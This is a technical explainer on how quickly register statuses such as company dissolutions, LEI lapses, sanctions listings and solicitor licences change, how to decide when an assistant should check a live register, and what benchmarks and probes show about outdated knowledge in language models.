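A register's yearly statistics give a rough λ, which is the number of changes in a year divided by the average number of entries that could have changed. The four quarterly releases from Companies House, the UK's company registry, total 787,261 dissolutions in the year to March 2026. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026) reports 5,479,045 companies on the register at the end of that year, 51,258 more than at the start. The average was therefore about 5.45 million, so λ is 0.144. The figures in Companies House's *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) give 0.135 for the previous year.

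Insolvency is much rarer. According to the Insolvency Service's *Company Insolvency Statistics July 2026* (2026), one company in 199 entered insolvency in the year to July 2026, so λ is about 0.005. The answer to "is this company still registered?" goes out of date nearly thirty times as fast as the answer to "has this company become insolvent?", so an assistant needs the rate for the exact question it is answering.

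Companies and other bodies also use legal entity identifiers (LEIs), codes that identify them in financial dealings. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, counted 1,123,008 lapsed identifiers in its *LEI Data Quality Report December 2025* (2026) and 1,187,480 in its *LEI Data Quality Report July 2026* (2026). The total rose by 64,472 in seven months, or about 110,500 a year. Subtracting lapsed identifiers from active entities leaves an average of about 1.9 million in force, so λ is about 0.059. The true rate must be higher, because each late renewal in those months offsets a new lapse in the count.

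With these rates, the formula 1 − e^(−λt) gives the following chances of a change:

| Change | λ per year | After one month | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK company dissolved | 0.144 | 1.2% | 13.4% | 25.1% |
| LEI lapsed, net of late renewals | 0.059 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| UK company enters insolvency | 0.005 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

For dissolutions, a developer can usually ignore reinstatement. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026) reports 1,642 restorations to the register in April to June 2026, compared with 156,515 companies struck off. For LEIs, late renewal is a form of reinstatement and may be common, so a developer would need to count lapses and renewals separately to use the two-rate formula.

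### How stale a copy of the register becomes

Many systems keep their own copy of a register and refresh it at intervals. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how much of such a copy is current. Their interest was in search engines, which store copies of web pages that change without notice.

Suppose that a system refreshes every entry once every I years. At time t after a refresh, an entry is still current with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval, from t = 0 to t = I, gives the average share of entries that are current:

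(1 − e^(−λI))/(λI)

At the dissolution rate of 0.144, a copy of the UK company register refreshed once a year would be 93.1 per cent current on average, with about 375,000 stale entries. Refreshing it monthly would make it 99.4 per cent current and reduce the stale entries to about 33,000.

When an entry changes once per refresh interval on average (λI = 1), visiting all entries in a fixed order keeps 63 per cent of them current, while making the same number of visits to entries picked at random keeps 50 per cent current. Cho and Garcia-Molina classify refreshing a page when a user requests it as random-order visiting.

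Despite that result, it is still worth looking up a firm when a user asks about it, because average freshness counts every entry equally, including the millions that nobody asks about. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* proposes a different measure, called embarrassment: how often a user clicks on a search result and finds that the page no longer fits the query. Looking up an entry at the time of the question does very well by this measure, however old the rest of the copy is. A developer who cannot do a lookup for every question can use the measure to decide which entries to refresh most often.

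### When a constant rate misleads

The formulas for change and freshness assume a Poisson process with a constant rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked this assumption against more than four months of data from 270 websites and found that it described the changes well. According to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), it remains the most standard assumption in web-crawling research. It fits registers less well, because the authorities that keep them follow procedures and calendars.

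The risk of dissolution depends on a company's age. Companies House gives an average age of 4.5 years for dissolved companies and 9.0 years for those on the register. If all companies faced the same risk, these averages would be the same, because the dissolved companies would be a random sample of the register. The rate of 0.144 is therefore too low for a young company and too high for an old one.

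The chance that a company's status has changed depends even more on whether removal has already begun. Companies House figures imply that 463,528 companies were in the course of dissolution at the end of December 2025. If all 190,836 dissolutions in the next quarter came from this group, 41 per cent of it was dissolved within three months. Some probably came by other routes, so the true share is a little lower. An assistant that sees "active – proposal to strike off" beside a company's name should not apply the average rate to that company.

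Official counts can also change sharply for reasons unrelated to the companies. A company legally dissolves when the registrar publishes a notice in the Gazette, the official journal, usually about a week after striking it off. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK July to September 2025* (2025) explains that about 27,000 companies had been struck off but not yet dissolved on 30 June 2025. The next quarter began and ended on a Tuesday, the day these notices are published, and dissolutions rose to 234,373. They then fell to 176,716, according to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK October to December 2025* (2026). In June 2026 an outage led the registry to pause some of its work, and strike-offs fell to 27,717 from 62,592 in May. A developer who estimated λ from June alone would get less than half the May rate.

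Other statuses end on a known date. An LEI lapses after twelve months if the holder has not renewed it, according to LEI Worldwide, which sells LEI services. The chance that it has lapsed is therefore zero until then and jumps on the anniversary. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) gives an overall renewal rate of 57.1 per cent. If this is the share of identifiers due for renewal that holders renewed on time, the survivor function falls from 100 to 57 per cent in a single step. An assistant that assumed a constant rate would check too often before the anniversary and trust the record too much after it. It can avoid both errors by storing the renewal date and checking the day after.

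Dean and Kanazawa allowed for such shapes by letting a survivor function have several straight pieces. They also treated a sudden drop in the function as a sign that the program had missed an event that ends many cases at once, such as an announcement that a factory is about to close for the day.

### The end of the Syria sanctions programme

Sometimes one decision changes hundreds of statuses. On 30 June 2025 President Trump signed an order that revoked six earlier executive orders on Syria, effective the next day. OFAC removed 518 people and entities from its main sanctions list, according to the Treasury press release reproduced in Iran Watch's *Treasury Implements President's Termination of Syria Sanctions (Excerpts)*. If removals followed a Poisson process and each entry independently had a 2 per cent chance of removal per year, OFAC would have removed 0.03 of them on an average day,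 and 518 removals on one day would be practically impossible.

A yearly average of removals is of little use here. Before the order, it would have made each listing look safe to rely on for months. A new average that included the 518 removals would make the assistant underestimate how long listings under other programmes last.

The legal basis stored with each record is more useful. As soon as the order came out, a system could have flagged and checked every listing based on any of the six revoked orders. It should not have deleted them, because OFAC's *Syria Sanctions Inactive and Archived* explains that the removals covered only people listed solely under those orders. The law firm Kelley Drye's *White House Terminates Most Syria Sanctions* reports that at the same time OFAC designated 139 people and entities affiliated with the former regime.

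Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, was on the US sanctions list under a counter-terrorism programme until 7 November 2025, according to OFAC. An assistant that read "the US has ended its Syria sanctions" in July 2025 and applied it to everyone connected with Syria would have wrongly cleared him for four months. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, an armed Islamist group, stayed on the list as a terrorist organisation until 24 August 2026.

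Some warning came on 23 May, five weeks before the order, when OFAC issued a general licence for Syria. A developer can write rules that raise λ for a group of records when such news appears. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* extends the standard crawling model to signals like this, which suggest a change but are sometimes wrong. In the UK, a first notice of compulsory strike-off is another such signal. Companies House counted 126,219 of these notices in April to June 2026 but only 67,815 compulsory strike-offs. The two figures cover partly different companies, and the June outage lowered the second, but the gap suggests that many companies are not struck off after a first notice. The notice is a reason to check sooner, and the company remains registered in the meantime. Signals inside the model may also show that a fact has changed, but an official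 notice is easier to interpret.

### Whether a model can estimate the rate

For many kinds of status, a developer will have no official figures and may be tempted to ask a language model how quickly the answer is likely to change. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) tested models on this task in *How often do Answers Change?* Their dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions sorted into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from "within an hour" to "never".

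Six models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters chose a class for each question. Without examples in the prompt, they chose the right one for 29 to 40 per cent of questions. With a few examples, the best model, Gemma 3, reached 52 per cent. Many of the wrong choices were close. When Piryani and colleagues also accepted the neighbouring classes, the largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, rose from 37 to 76 per cent without examples. Small errors can still matter, because if "a few years" means three, confusing it with "a year" changes λ by a factor of three, and with it the time an assistant can wait before checking.

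The class counted as correct for each question was the one that the language model Llama 3.3 chose most often in 13 attempts. People also classified a sample of 240 questions, and their majority choice matched Llama's 76 per cent of the time. The scores therefore partly measure how well the six models agree with Llama. All six are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may well do better.

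The more worrying result concerns the 1,121 questions whose rate of change depends on the circumstances. The Olympic medal table, for example, changes by the hour during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma 3 each question with two descriptions of the circumstances that called for different classes. With examples in the prompt, it was right 47 per cent of the time for one description and 45 per cent for the other, but right for both only 14.8 per cent of the time. That figure would have been about 21 per cent if the two answers had been independent, so the model probably often chose the same class for both descriptions.

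A regulator is unlikely to suspend a given firm's licence in an ordinary month, but much more likely to do so after opening an investigation. A model that barely adjusts its estimate when the circumstances change would miss the cases where a check matters most. It is safer to take the normal suspension rate from a register's statistics and define in advance which events raise it.

### When a check is worth its cost

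Let p be the probability that the stored status is wrong, C the cost of giving a wrong answer and K the cost of a check, including the user's wait. Answering without a check has an expected cost of p × C. Checking costs K and, if the register is right, prevents the error. The assistant should therefore check when:

p × C > K

If the register is wrong or late with probability q, a check reduces the chance of error only from p to q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × C > K.

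For Harlow and Pike, the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose a false "licensed" costs a client £20,000 on average, because some clients lose a deposit, and a false "suspended" costs the firm a £1,500 fee. An automated lookup costs £1, and having an employee phone the regulator costs £50. As before, λ is 0.02 and μ is 1.

To find how long a stored "active" can go without a check, set the chance that it is wrong equal to K/C and solve for t:

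t = −ln(1 − (K/C)(λ+μ)/λ)/(λ+μ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a stored "suspended", the λ in the denominator of the inner fraction becomes μ. The results are:

| Stored status | Expected cost of not checking on 1 December | Age at which a £1 check pays | Age at which a £50 check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, last seen at the end of January | £225 | 22 hours | 49 days |
| Suspended, last seen on 1 April | £725 | 6 hours | 12 days |

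Wrongly reporting "suspended" does less than a tenth as much harm as wrongly reporting "licensed", but the assistant should check a stored suspension sooner because suspensions end much faster than licences do. A developer who considered only the harm from each mistake would wrongly have the assistant check the licence sooner. On 1 December, both statuses are old enough to justify even the telephone call.

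The exact rates matter little when a check is cheap. If λ were ten times lower, at 0.002, answering from the January memory would still have an expected cost of about £23, compared with £1 for the lookup. Better estimates are worth the effort mainly when a check is slow or expensive, or when a system must choose which of a million stored entries to refresh first.

Some firms close for good, but the formula assumes that every inactive firm may return. As a result, with these numbers, the chance that a firm last seen active is now inactive never rises above 2 per cent, however old the observation, and a check that cost more than £392 would never be worth making. To account for permanent closures, a developer needs a third status, permanently closed, that a firm cannot leave. The chance that an old "active" is wrong then keeps rising with time.

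People do not ask about firms at random, either. Someone who asks whether Harlow and Pike is allowed to practise may have heard a rumour or received an odd email, so the firms people ask about are probably more likely than the average firm on the register to have lost their licence. A developer can measure this by logging how often lookups contradict the stored status, and use that rate instead of the register's.

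C also depends on whose losses count, because a false "suspended" mostly harms the firm and not the client who asked. If a developer counts only its own users' losses, C for a false "suspended" falls to the small cost of finding another solicitor. If that cost is £20, the expected cost of relying on the April news page is less than £10. The £1 lookup is still worth making, but the £50 telephone call is not, and the assistant would keep turning clients away from a firm that is about as likely as not to be open.

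## Finding out what the model remembers, and as of when

The checking rule in the last section depends on how old the assistant's information is. Unlike a row copied from a register, a fact the model remembers from training has no observation date. The obvious substitute is the model's stated training cutoff, but that can be wrong by years for a particular fact.

### Why a stated cutoff does not date a fact

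A model's stated cutoff doesn't indicate how much of the training text concerned any one firm. Suppose the SRA had suspended Harlow and Pike in November 2025, two months before the model's cutoff of January 2026. The training text might then include a short notice and perhaps one local news story about the suspension, alongside almost seven years of directory entries, reviews and web pages describing the firm as authorised. Text that appears more often has more influence on the weights, so the model could easily still call the firm active.

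*Facts Fade Fast* (2025), which examined outdated medical knowledge in language models, found this kind of imbalance in the training data of the OLMo models. The earliest medical studies had the most mentions, and the number fell almost steadily for later years, because older studies had more time to spread across the web. The paper suggests that this is one reason models retain outdated findings, but does not test it. The imbalance may be worse for licences, because a small firm's suspension may attract no comment, whereas a medical finding attracts further papers.

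### Measuring where knowledge ends

The effective cutoff is a more useful date. It is the date up to which tests show that a model knows facts of a given kind. A tester finds it by asking the model about many facts with known dates and looking for the date after which accuracy falls.

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. Each fact is a monthly economic figure, a month-end share price or an interest-rate decision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. For economic figures and share prices, the model chose between four values, each roughly one typical monthly change apart. For the Federal Reserve's decisions, it chose between a rise, a cut and no change.

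A model can get many such questions right by assuming that nothing changed. For 47 per cent of the figures and prices, the correct option was the one closest to the previous month's value, so Qian and colleagues excluded those questions when measuring knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78 per cent of months, so they calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged rates, then averaged the three. After the exclusions, 1,340 facts remained, on which guessing would score about 27 per cent.

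They defined the effective cutoff as the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and the model's 2015–2020 accuracy. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although the stated cutoff was December 2023.

Anyone adapting this test to licences would need similar controls. At the invented rates used for firms like Harlow and Pike, about 98 per cent of firms are active at any time, so a model that called every firm active would score about 98 per cent even if it had stored nothing about any of them. Averaging its accuracy on active firms with its accuracy on suspended ones would lower its score to 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

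Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench* from news instead of financial data. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. One is about the date of an actor's death. The tested models answered in their own words or wrote "I don't know", and another model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then ordered the scores by event date and searched for changepoints, where the average score shifts abruptly. It can find several changepoints in one model, so it does not assume that knowledge ends on a single day.

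For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the final drop but hides the decline almost two years earlier. Other models gave the following results:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
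| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues found that twelve models from nine developers had their first changepoint in February 2023. They suggest that an early changepoint may mark the boundary between two phases of a model's training, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. A shared cause seems more likely, such as a change in the public web text that all nine use or in the difficulty of the questions.

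Refusals also affect the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 per cent of questions about events after its last changepoint. A developer can train a model to decline questions about recent events even if its training data covered them, so a low score doesn't always mean that the fact is missing from the weights.

The two benchmarks give effective cutoffs for Llama-3.3-70B that are roughly two years apart. News stories and exact monthly figures are different kinds of fact, and a model may retain one much longer than the other. The financial result is also harder to date, because the model got only 43 per cent of the controlled facts right overall, which left less room for a visible drop in accuracy. In any case, a developer cannot apply an effective cutoff measured on one kind of fact to another. For a UK company last known to be active, the dissolution rate of 0.144 gives a 34 per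 cent chance that its status will have changed by 1 December 2026 if the memory dates from the end of 2023, and 54 per cent if it dates from mid-2021. Neither benchmark covers company registrations or licences, so a developer would have to write questions from the register's dated decisions.

### What a model reports about its own knowledge

It would be simpler to ask the model what it knows. Another part of FinDendro did this by listing each value twice among the options, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission of not knowing. GPT-5 chose an "I know this value" option for 38 per cent of all 2,226 facts, although it had answered 76 per cent of the 1,340 controlled ones correctly. The gap is approximate because the two figures cover different sets of facts. GPT-5 was right 95 per cent of the time when it claimed to know a fact, and still right 61 per cent of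 the time when it denied knowing.

GPT-5's denials may be more reasonable than they look. Picking the right value from four options takes less knowledge than stating it unprompted, so a model that faintly remembers a share price could pick it out and still be right to deny that it can state it. Share prices account for much of the gap between what GPT-5 got right and what it claimed to know, since it got 59 per cent of them right but claimed to know 5 per cent.

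Overclaiming is more dangerous in an assistant that uses its own confidence to decide whether to check a register. Two small Qwen models from Alibaba claimed to know about 70 per cent of the facts but got only 36 or 37 per cent right. Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know facts dated as late as early 2023, seven quarters past the point where its accuracy fell to chance. An assistant built on any of these models would skip many of the checks it needed.

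Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date does not limit its memory to that date. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to predict each value as if it were the end of the previous month, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. Similarly, when an assistant writes "as of January 2026", the date may not match what the model remembers, so a developer should not store it as an observation date.

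Many systems also tell the model today's date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treat as the current one. They measured the year implied by a model's grammar by giving it the words "In 2015 there", "In 2016 there" and so on, and finding the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more probable than "was" or "were". Across 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. They also asked models directly what year it was. In the OLMo2 models, the answer became consistent only during later training on example instructions and replies.

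Telling a model the date affects the year it states very differently from the year its verbs imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a small OLMo2 model with 351 different years given as the current one. The model repeated the given year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but its verbs implied that year in only 1.7 per cent. Results for newer models varied widely, without a clear pattern. In the Qwen3.5 family, the implied year matched the given year for 36 per cent of target years in the model with 2 billion parameters, 1 per cent in the one with 9 billion and 53 per cent in the one with 27 billion.

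An assistant can therefore state correctly that it is December 2026 while writing as if the present were the end of its training data, so a correct answer to "what is today's date?" is poor evidence that the model uses the date elsewhere. The study measured verb tense, and two attempts to recover the current year from factual questions gave no clear result, so it does not show that such a model would also give an outdated licence status.

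### When the old and new values are both stored

An outdated answer does not always mean that the model lacks the newer value. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied cases in which a model has stored both and the old one wins. They call this parametric temporal conflict. Let q be a plain question, such as who heads a company, and d a date that falls in the new office-holder's term. Let P be the probability that the model assigns to an answer. There is a conflict when:

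P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, d) ≫ P(old | q, d)

The model gives the old name a higher probability when the question has no date, and gives the new name a clearly higher probability when it does. Hossain and colleagues also required the new name's probability in the dated question to average at least about 5 per cent per token (a word or part of a word). Without this condition, a model could rate the new name as more likely than the old one while giving both very low probabilities, which would hardly count as having learned the new name.

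They applied the definition to 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. The offices were head of state, head of government, chief executive, head coach and chairperson. Among the changes that met the probability requirement, the conflict rate was 4.1 per cent for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 7.1 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 8.5 per cent for Mistral-7B and 10.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

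Putting a date such as "In 2024:" before the question made the model prefer the new name in 61 to 81 per cent of the conflicts. Telling it to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15 to 42 per cent. A developer who relies on what the model learned in training should therefore put a date in the question instead of asking for current information.

Hossain and colleagues selected cases in which the model rated the new name above the old one when the question began with "As of" and a date. The recovery figure of 61 to 81 per cent therefore measures how often a second wording of the date also worked, not the share of all outdated answers that a date would correct. The models also only had to rate two given names. When they wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text instead of a name, and no method reliably got them to produce the new name.

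Conflicts also explain only a small part of the preference for old names. Each model preferred the old name in 53 or 54 per cent of the 8,746 cases, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance if it knew neither name. Of the cases where Llama-3.1-8B preferred the old name, 596, or about one in eight, met the definition of a conflict. For the smallest model, the figure was 101, or about one in fifty. In most of the rest, the model had probably not stored the new name, or had stored it too weakly for a date to bring it out.

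Larger models also tend to give the old value. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, found that 12 of 16 models, including current ones, gave only the old answer 89 to 100 per cent of the time when given no date. Someone who tested such a model only with undated questions would wrongly conclude that it had never learned of the reform. A test of what a model remembers should therefore ask each question both with and without a date.

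### How a date changes the answer

Hossain and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the date has its effect. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A researcher runs the model on the dated question and saves the last token's activations at one layer. The researcher then runs the model on the undated question, replaces the last token's activations at that layer with the saved ones, and lets the model finish. If the answer switches from the old name to the new one, the saved activations contained enough information to change it.

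Patching at the most effective layer of each model switched the answer in 72 to 85 per cent of conflicts. Several neighbouring layers, all in the upper part of the model, worked almost as well. Since the patch contained no outside facts except the date, this supports the view that the new name was available in the weights, but it does not show where the fact is stored. Hossain and colleagues also tried adding a fixed adjustment to the activations, based on the average shift that a date causes. At a much earlier layer, where patching had almost no effect, this adjustment changed at least as many answers as it did at the layer where patching worked best. The best layer for patching may therefore not be the right one to edit when correcting a status in the weights.

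Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use the year in a question, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 or 2020. By preventing parts of the model from using the year, they found two routes by which it affects the answer. In the early and middle layers, the year changes the activations for the person's name so that they favour the club he played for that year. From the middle layers onwards, the last token of the question also draws on the year directly. The models use both routes for most questions.

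The change to the name's activations was largely specific to that person. When Niwa and colleagues replaced this change with a general adjustment for the year, estimated from other people, they recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. A date therefore seems to help the model select among values already stored for the subject. They studied only questions that the models could answer correctly for at least two years with different answers, so their findings cover only successful recall. If the training text for Harlow and Pike contained only "authorised", the model would have no other status for a date to select.

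### Whether a model carries a sign that a fact has changed

If a fact changes after the model's training data end, no wording of the question can recover the new value. The model might still contain some sign that the value it learned is unreliable. Research on this began with the simpler question of whether models distinguish facts that can change from facts that cannot.

In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to separate changeable facts, such as a player's team, from permanent ones. They studied six Llama and Falcon models with about 7 billion parameters each, and tested the probe on kinds of fact it had not seen in training. The probe was right 74 to 88 per cent of the time when separating changeable facts from permanent facts with several correct answers, such as a country's neighbours. A classifier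 that used only the words of the question templates scored 60 per cent. How well known the subjects were could not explain the result either.

The models were also less confident about changeable facts. Llama-2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.28 for these facts and 0.55 for permanent facts with one answer. MuLan and a similar study, DynamicQA, reached conflicting conclusions. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated both sets of experiments and examined how differences in data and scoring contributed to the conflict.

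MuLan's probe can indicate that a licence is the kind of thing that changes, but a developer already knows that. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a particular fact had changed since the model's cutoff. Their data covered 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. They counted a fact as "drifted" if Wikidata's answer for April 2026 differed from its answer for the model's cutoff date.

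They trained a separate drift probe for each of six models, as follows:

1. The model answers a question about each fact, and the researchers save its activations, h, at the start of the answer.
2. The probe computes σ(w·h + b). It multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is high for facts that drifted and low for the others. This uses 80 per cent of the facts.
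4. The researchers test the probe on the other 20 per cent. They use only questions about years after the model's cutoff year, because otherwise the probe could do well just by detecting a recent year in the question.

Elbadry and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen drifted fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The drift probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's confidence, its consistency or signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. A model can repeat an old name with complete confidence. Among one common type of outdated answer, 31 per cent had less uncertainty than the median correct answer.

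They then simulated an assistant that could check only 20 per cent of its answers. The table gives the share of drifted facts it would catch with each method of choosing what to check. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, and the change-rate method uses how often the fact had changed before the cutoff.

| Method | All questions | Fact had changed before | No earlier change |
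|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Entropy | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| Change rate | 49% | 52% | 20% |
| Drift probe | 63% | 64% | 48% |

The last column matters most for licences, although only 8 per cent of the questions fell into it. Most firms on a register have probably never been suspended, and Harlow and Pike had not been either before March 2026. For such facts, the probe's lead over entropy shrinks from 18 points to 4.

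The probe also improved the final answers less than these figures suggest. When 20 per cent of answers were checked, overall accuracy was 76.5 per cent if the answers to check were selected by the probe, 73.0 per cent if by entropy and 71.7 per cent if at random. Many wrong answers were names that had never been correct, which the probe is not designed to detect. When a register lookup takes almost no effort, nearly every status is worth looking up under the checking rule, so there is little reason to use a probe to skip any. A probe could be more useful where each check requires a telephone call.

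### How a probe can predict changes after training

A model cannot store an event that happened after its training data ends, so the probe must be using something else. The activations may reflect how often a club replaces its coach, how long the current one has served, or whether a chair had announced plans to retire. The training text may also run a little past the stated cutoff.

Some of the information about events after the cutoff could also have come from the probe's labels rather than from the model. Elbadry and colleagues took the labels from a 2026 copy of Wikidata, so the probe learned from what had happened to hundreds of other offices after the cutoff. If many heads of government with terms ending in the same year had left office, the probe could learn to give a high score to others like them.

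To check whether the probe only learns which facts tend to change, Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a change-rate baseline. The baseline uses the formula from the last section, 1 − e^(−λt), with λ estimated from each fact's own history. On facts with at least one earlier change, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe 0.91. When they scored each kind of office separately and averaged the results, the baseline reached 0.74 and the probe 0.88. The probe therefore does more than separate coaches, who change often, from owners, who change less.

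This is inconclusive because the baseline is quite weak. It uses the number of past changes, but not how long the present holder has served or when the term ends. The strike-off proposals in the last section showed how much such details can matter. Nobody has compared the probe with a baseline that uses this information.

A second experiment tested whether the score depends on the model. The researchers chose facts that had changed between the cutoffs of two models and asked both the same questions. The model with the earlier cutoff, for which the fact had drifted, received the higher score in at least 97.5 per cent of cases, which fixed features of the question cannot explain. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels for its own cutoff, so the labels could account for part of the difference. One comparison also used 985 questions, more than a fifth of the full set of 3,511, so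 it may have included facts on which the probes had trained.

The probe most likely estimates how likely a fact is to have changed, using more clues than a count of past changes. That estimate could help an assistant choose what to check, but it doesn't show that the model has detected the change itself.

Elbadry and colleagues counted how often the office-holders appeared near a date in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest, where a small law firm would probably belong. AUROC also fell when the probe was tested on kinds of fact it had not been trained on. In an extended set with 18 kinds, it averaged 0.82 when the probe was trained on 17 and tested on the remaining one, and 0.79 when the probe was trained on the original four and tested on the other 14. A developer could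 do better by training on past licence decisions, but would need the register's history to label them, and a system with access to the register can look up the answer.

### Why conflicts are harder to detect

Hossain and colleagues also trained a probe to detect conflicts between stored values, but its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, close to guessing. This is compatible with the success of the drift probe because the two probes detect different things. A conflict arises when a fact changed early enough for the model to store the new value alongside the old one, whereas drift happens after the cutoff, so the model lacks the new value.

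General facts about the world, such as the length of a term of office, can help predict drift, but a conflict depends more on how often each name appeared in the particular model's training text. The four models in the conflict study had 1,287 conflicts in total, but only 6 of these occurred in all four, so a probe could learn little from the facts themselves. The probes also had few examples to learn from, between 101 and 596 conflicts per model. The two teams used different models and took activations from different points in the text, so the size of the gap between their results means little.

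The drift probe cannot substitute for the missing conflict detector. Elbadry and colleagues looked separately at wrong answers that named a former office-holder although the fact had not changed since the cutoff. On average, the probe scored these as unchanged in all six models. Those scores were correct, because the probe is meant to detect only changes since the cutoff, but an assistant that used it to decide what to check would tend not to check these outdated answers.

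None of the studies in this section tested licences, company registrations or sanctions. The conflict and drift experiments used open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Both kinds of probe need access to a model's activations, which a developer who pays to use a model over the internet does not normally have.

Office-holders also differ from status facts in how they change. Elbadry and colleagues kept only years in which one holder served throughout, so an interruption like Harlow and Pike's three-month suspension would not appear in their data. They also define drift as a difference between the answer at the cutoff and the answer now, so the firm's status would count as changed in April 2026 but unchanged in December, after the SRA had reinstated it.

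## Looking the status up in the right register

The SRA decides whether Harlow and Pike may act for a house buyer on 1 December 2026, so testing a model's memory cannot settle the question. The SRA publishes the result in a register that anyone can search, but an assistant still has to pick the right register, find the right entry and read it correctly.

### The steps of a lookup

For Harlow and Pike, a lookup would go like this:

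1. Choose the issuing authority and the territory. The user wants legal work done in England, so the assistant starts with the SRA. For a mortgage broker, it would need the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK.
2. Resolve the entity, which means working out which firm the user has in mind. The assistant searches the register for the name, compares the address with what the user gave, and takes the firm's number from the entry. If two entries fit, it asks the user.
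3. Query the live register with that number, instead of reading a search engine's copy or a review site.
4. Read both the status and its scope.
5. Store the dates. The software saves the dates of the decision and its publication if the register gives them, and takes the observation date from its own clock.

Assistants can easily overlook the scope of a firm's authorisation. The FCA (2024) says its public Firm Checker tool covers both whether it has authorised a firm and whether the firm has permission to provide the service the user wants. A firm with permission to arrange loans may have none to advise on pensions, so an assistant that read only the first result could approve a firm for work it has no permission to do.

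A developer can use ordinary code to query the register and handle the dates. The language model is most useful for working out which authority and which firm the user means.

### Copies, badges and cloned firms

Suppose that a search engine saved a copy of Harlow and Pike's register page on 1 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 May. An assistant could then find the following on two different days:

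| Where it looks | 15 April 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine's copy | Active | Suspended |
| "SRA-regulated" badge on a review site | Regulated | Regulated |
| Live register | Suspended | Active |

The search engine's copy is wrong on both days, first in the firm's favour and then against it, and an assistant could not tell from the copy alone that it was out of date. The badge looks the same throughout, so it gives no information about the suspension.

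Copies of a regulator's pages have the same problem. According to an older copy of the SRA's guidance, the SRA generally removes decisions from its website automatically after three years. The SRA has since replaced that rule for new decisions. An assistant that retrieved the old copy could quote it accurately but misstate the rule for new decisions.

A missing badge is weak evidence too. The SRA requires firms to display a digital badge on their websites, but some don't. In October 2022 it told Archstone Solicitors to bring its website into line with the rules and take down a former one. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) found that neither site complied over about the next two years. Legal Futures' *SDT fines solicitor and firm for website transparency failures* reports that the badge was among the missing items. The firm was authorised, subject to SRA conditions, so an assistant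 that took the missing badge for a missing licence would have been wrong.

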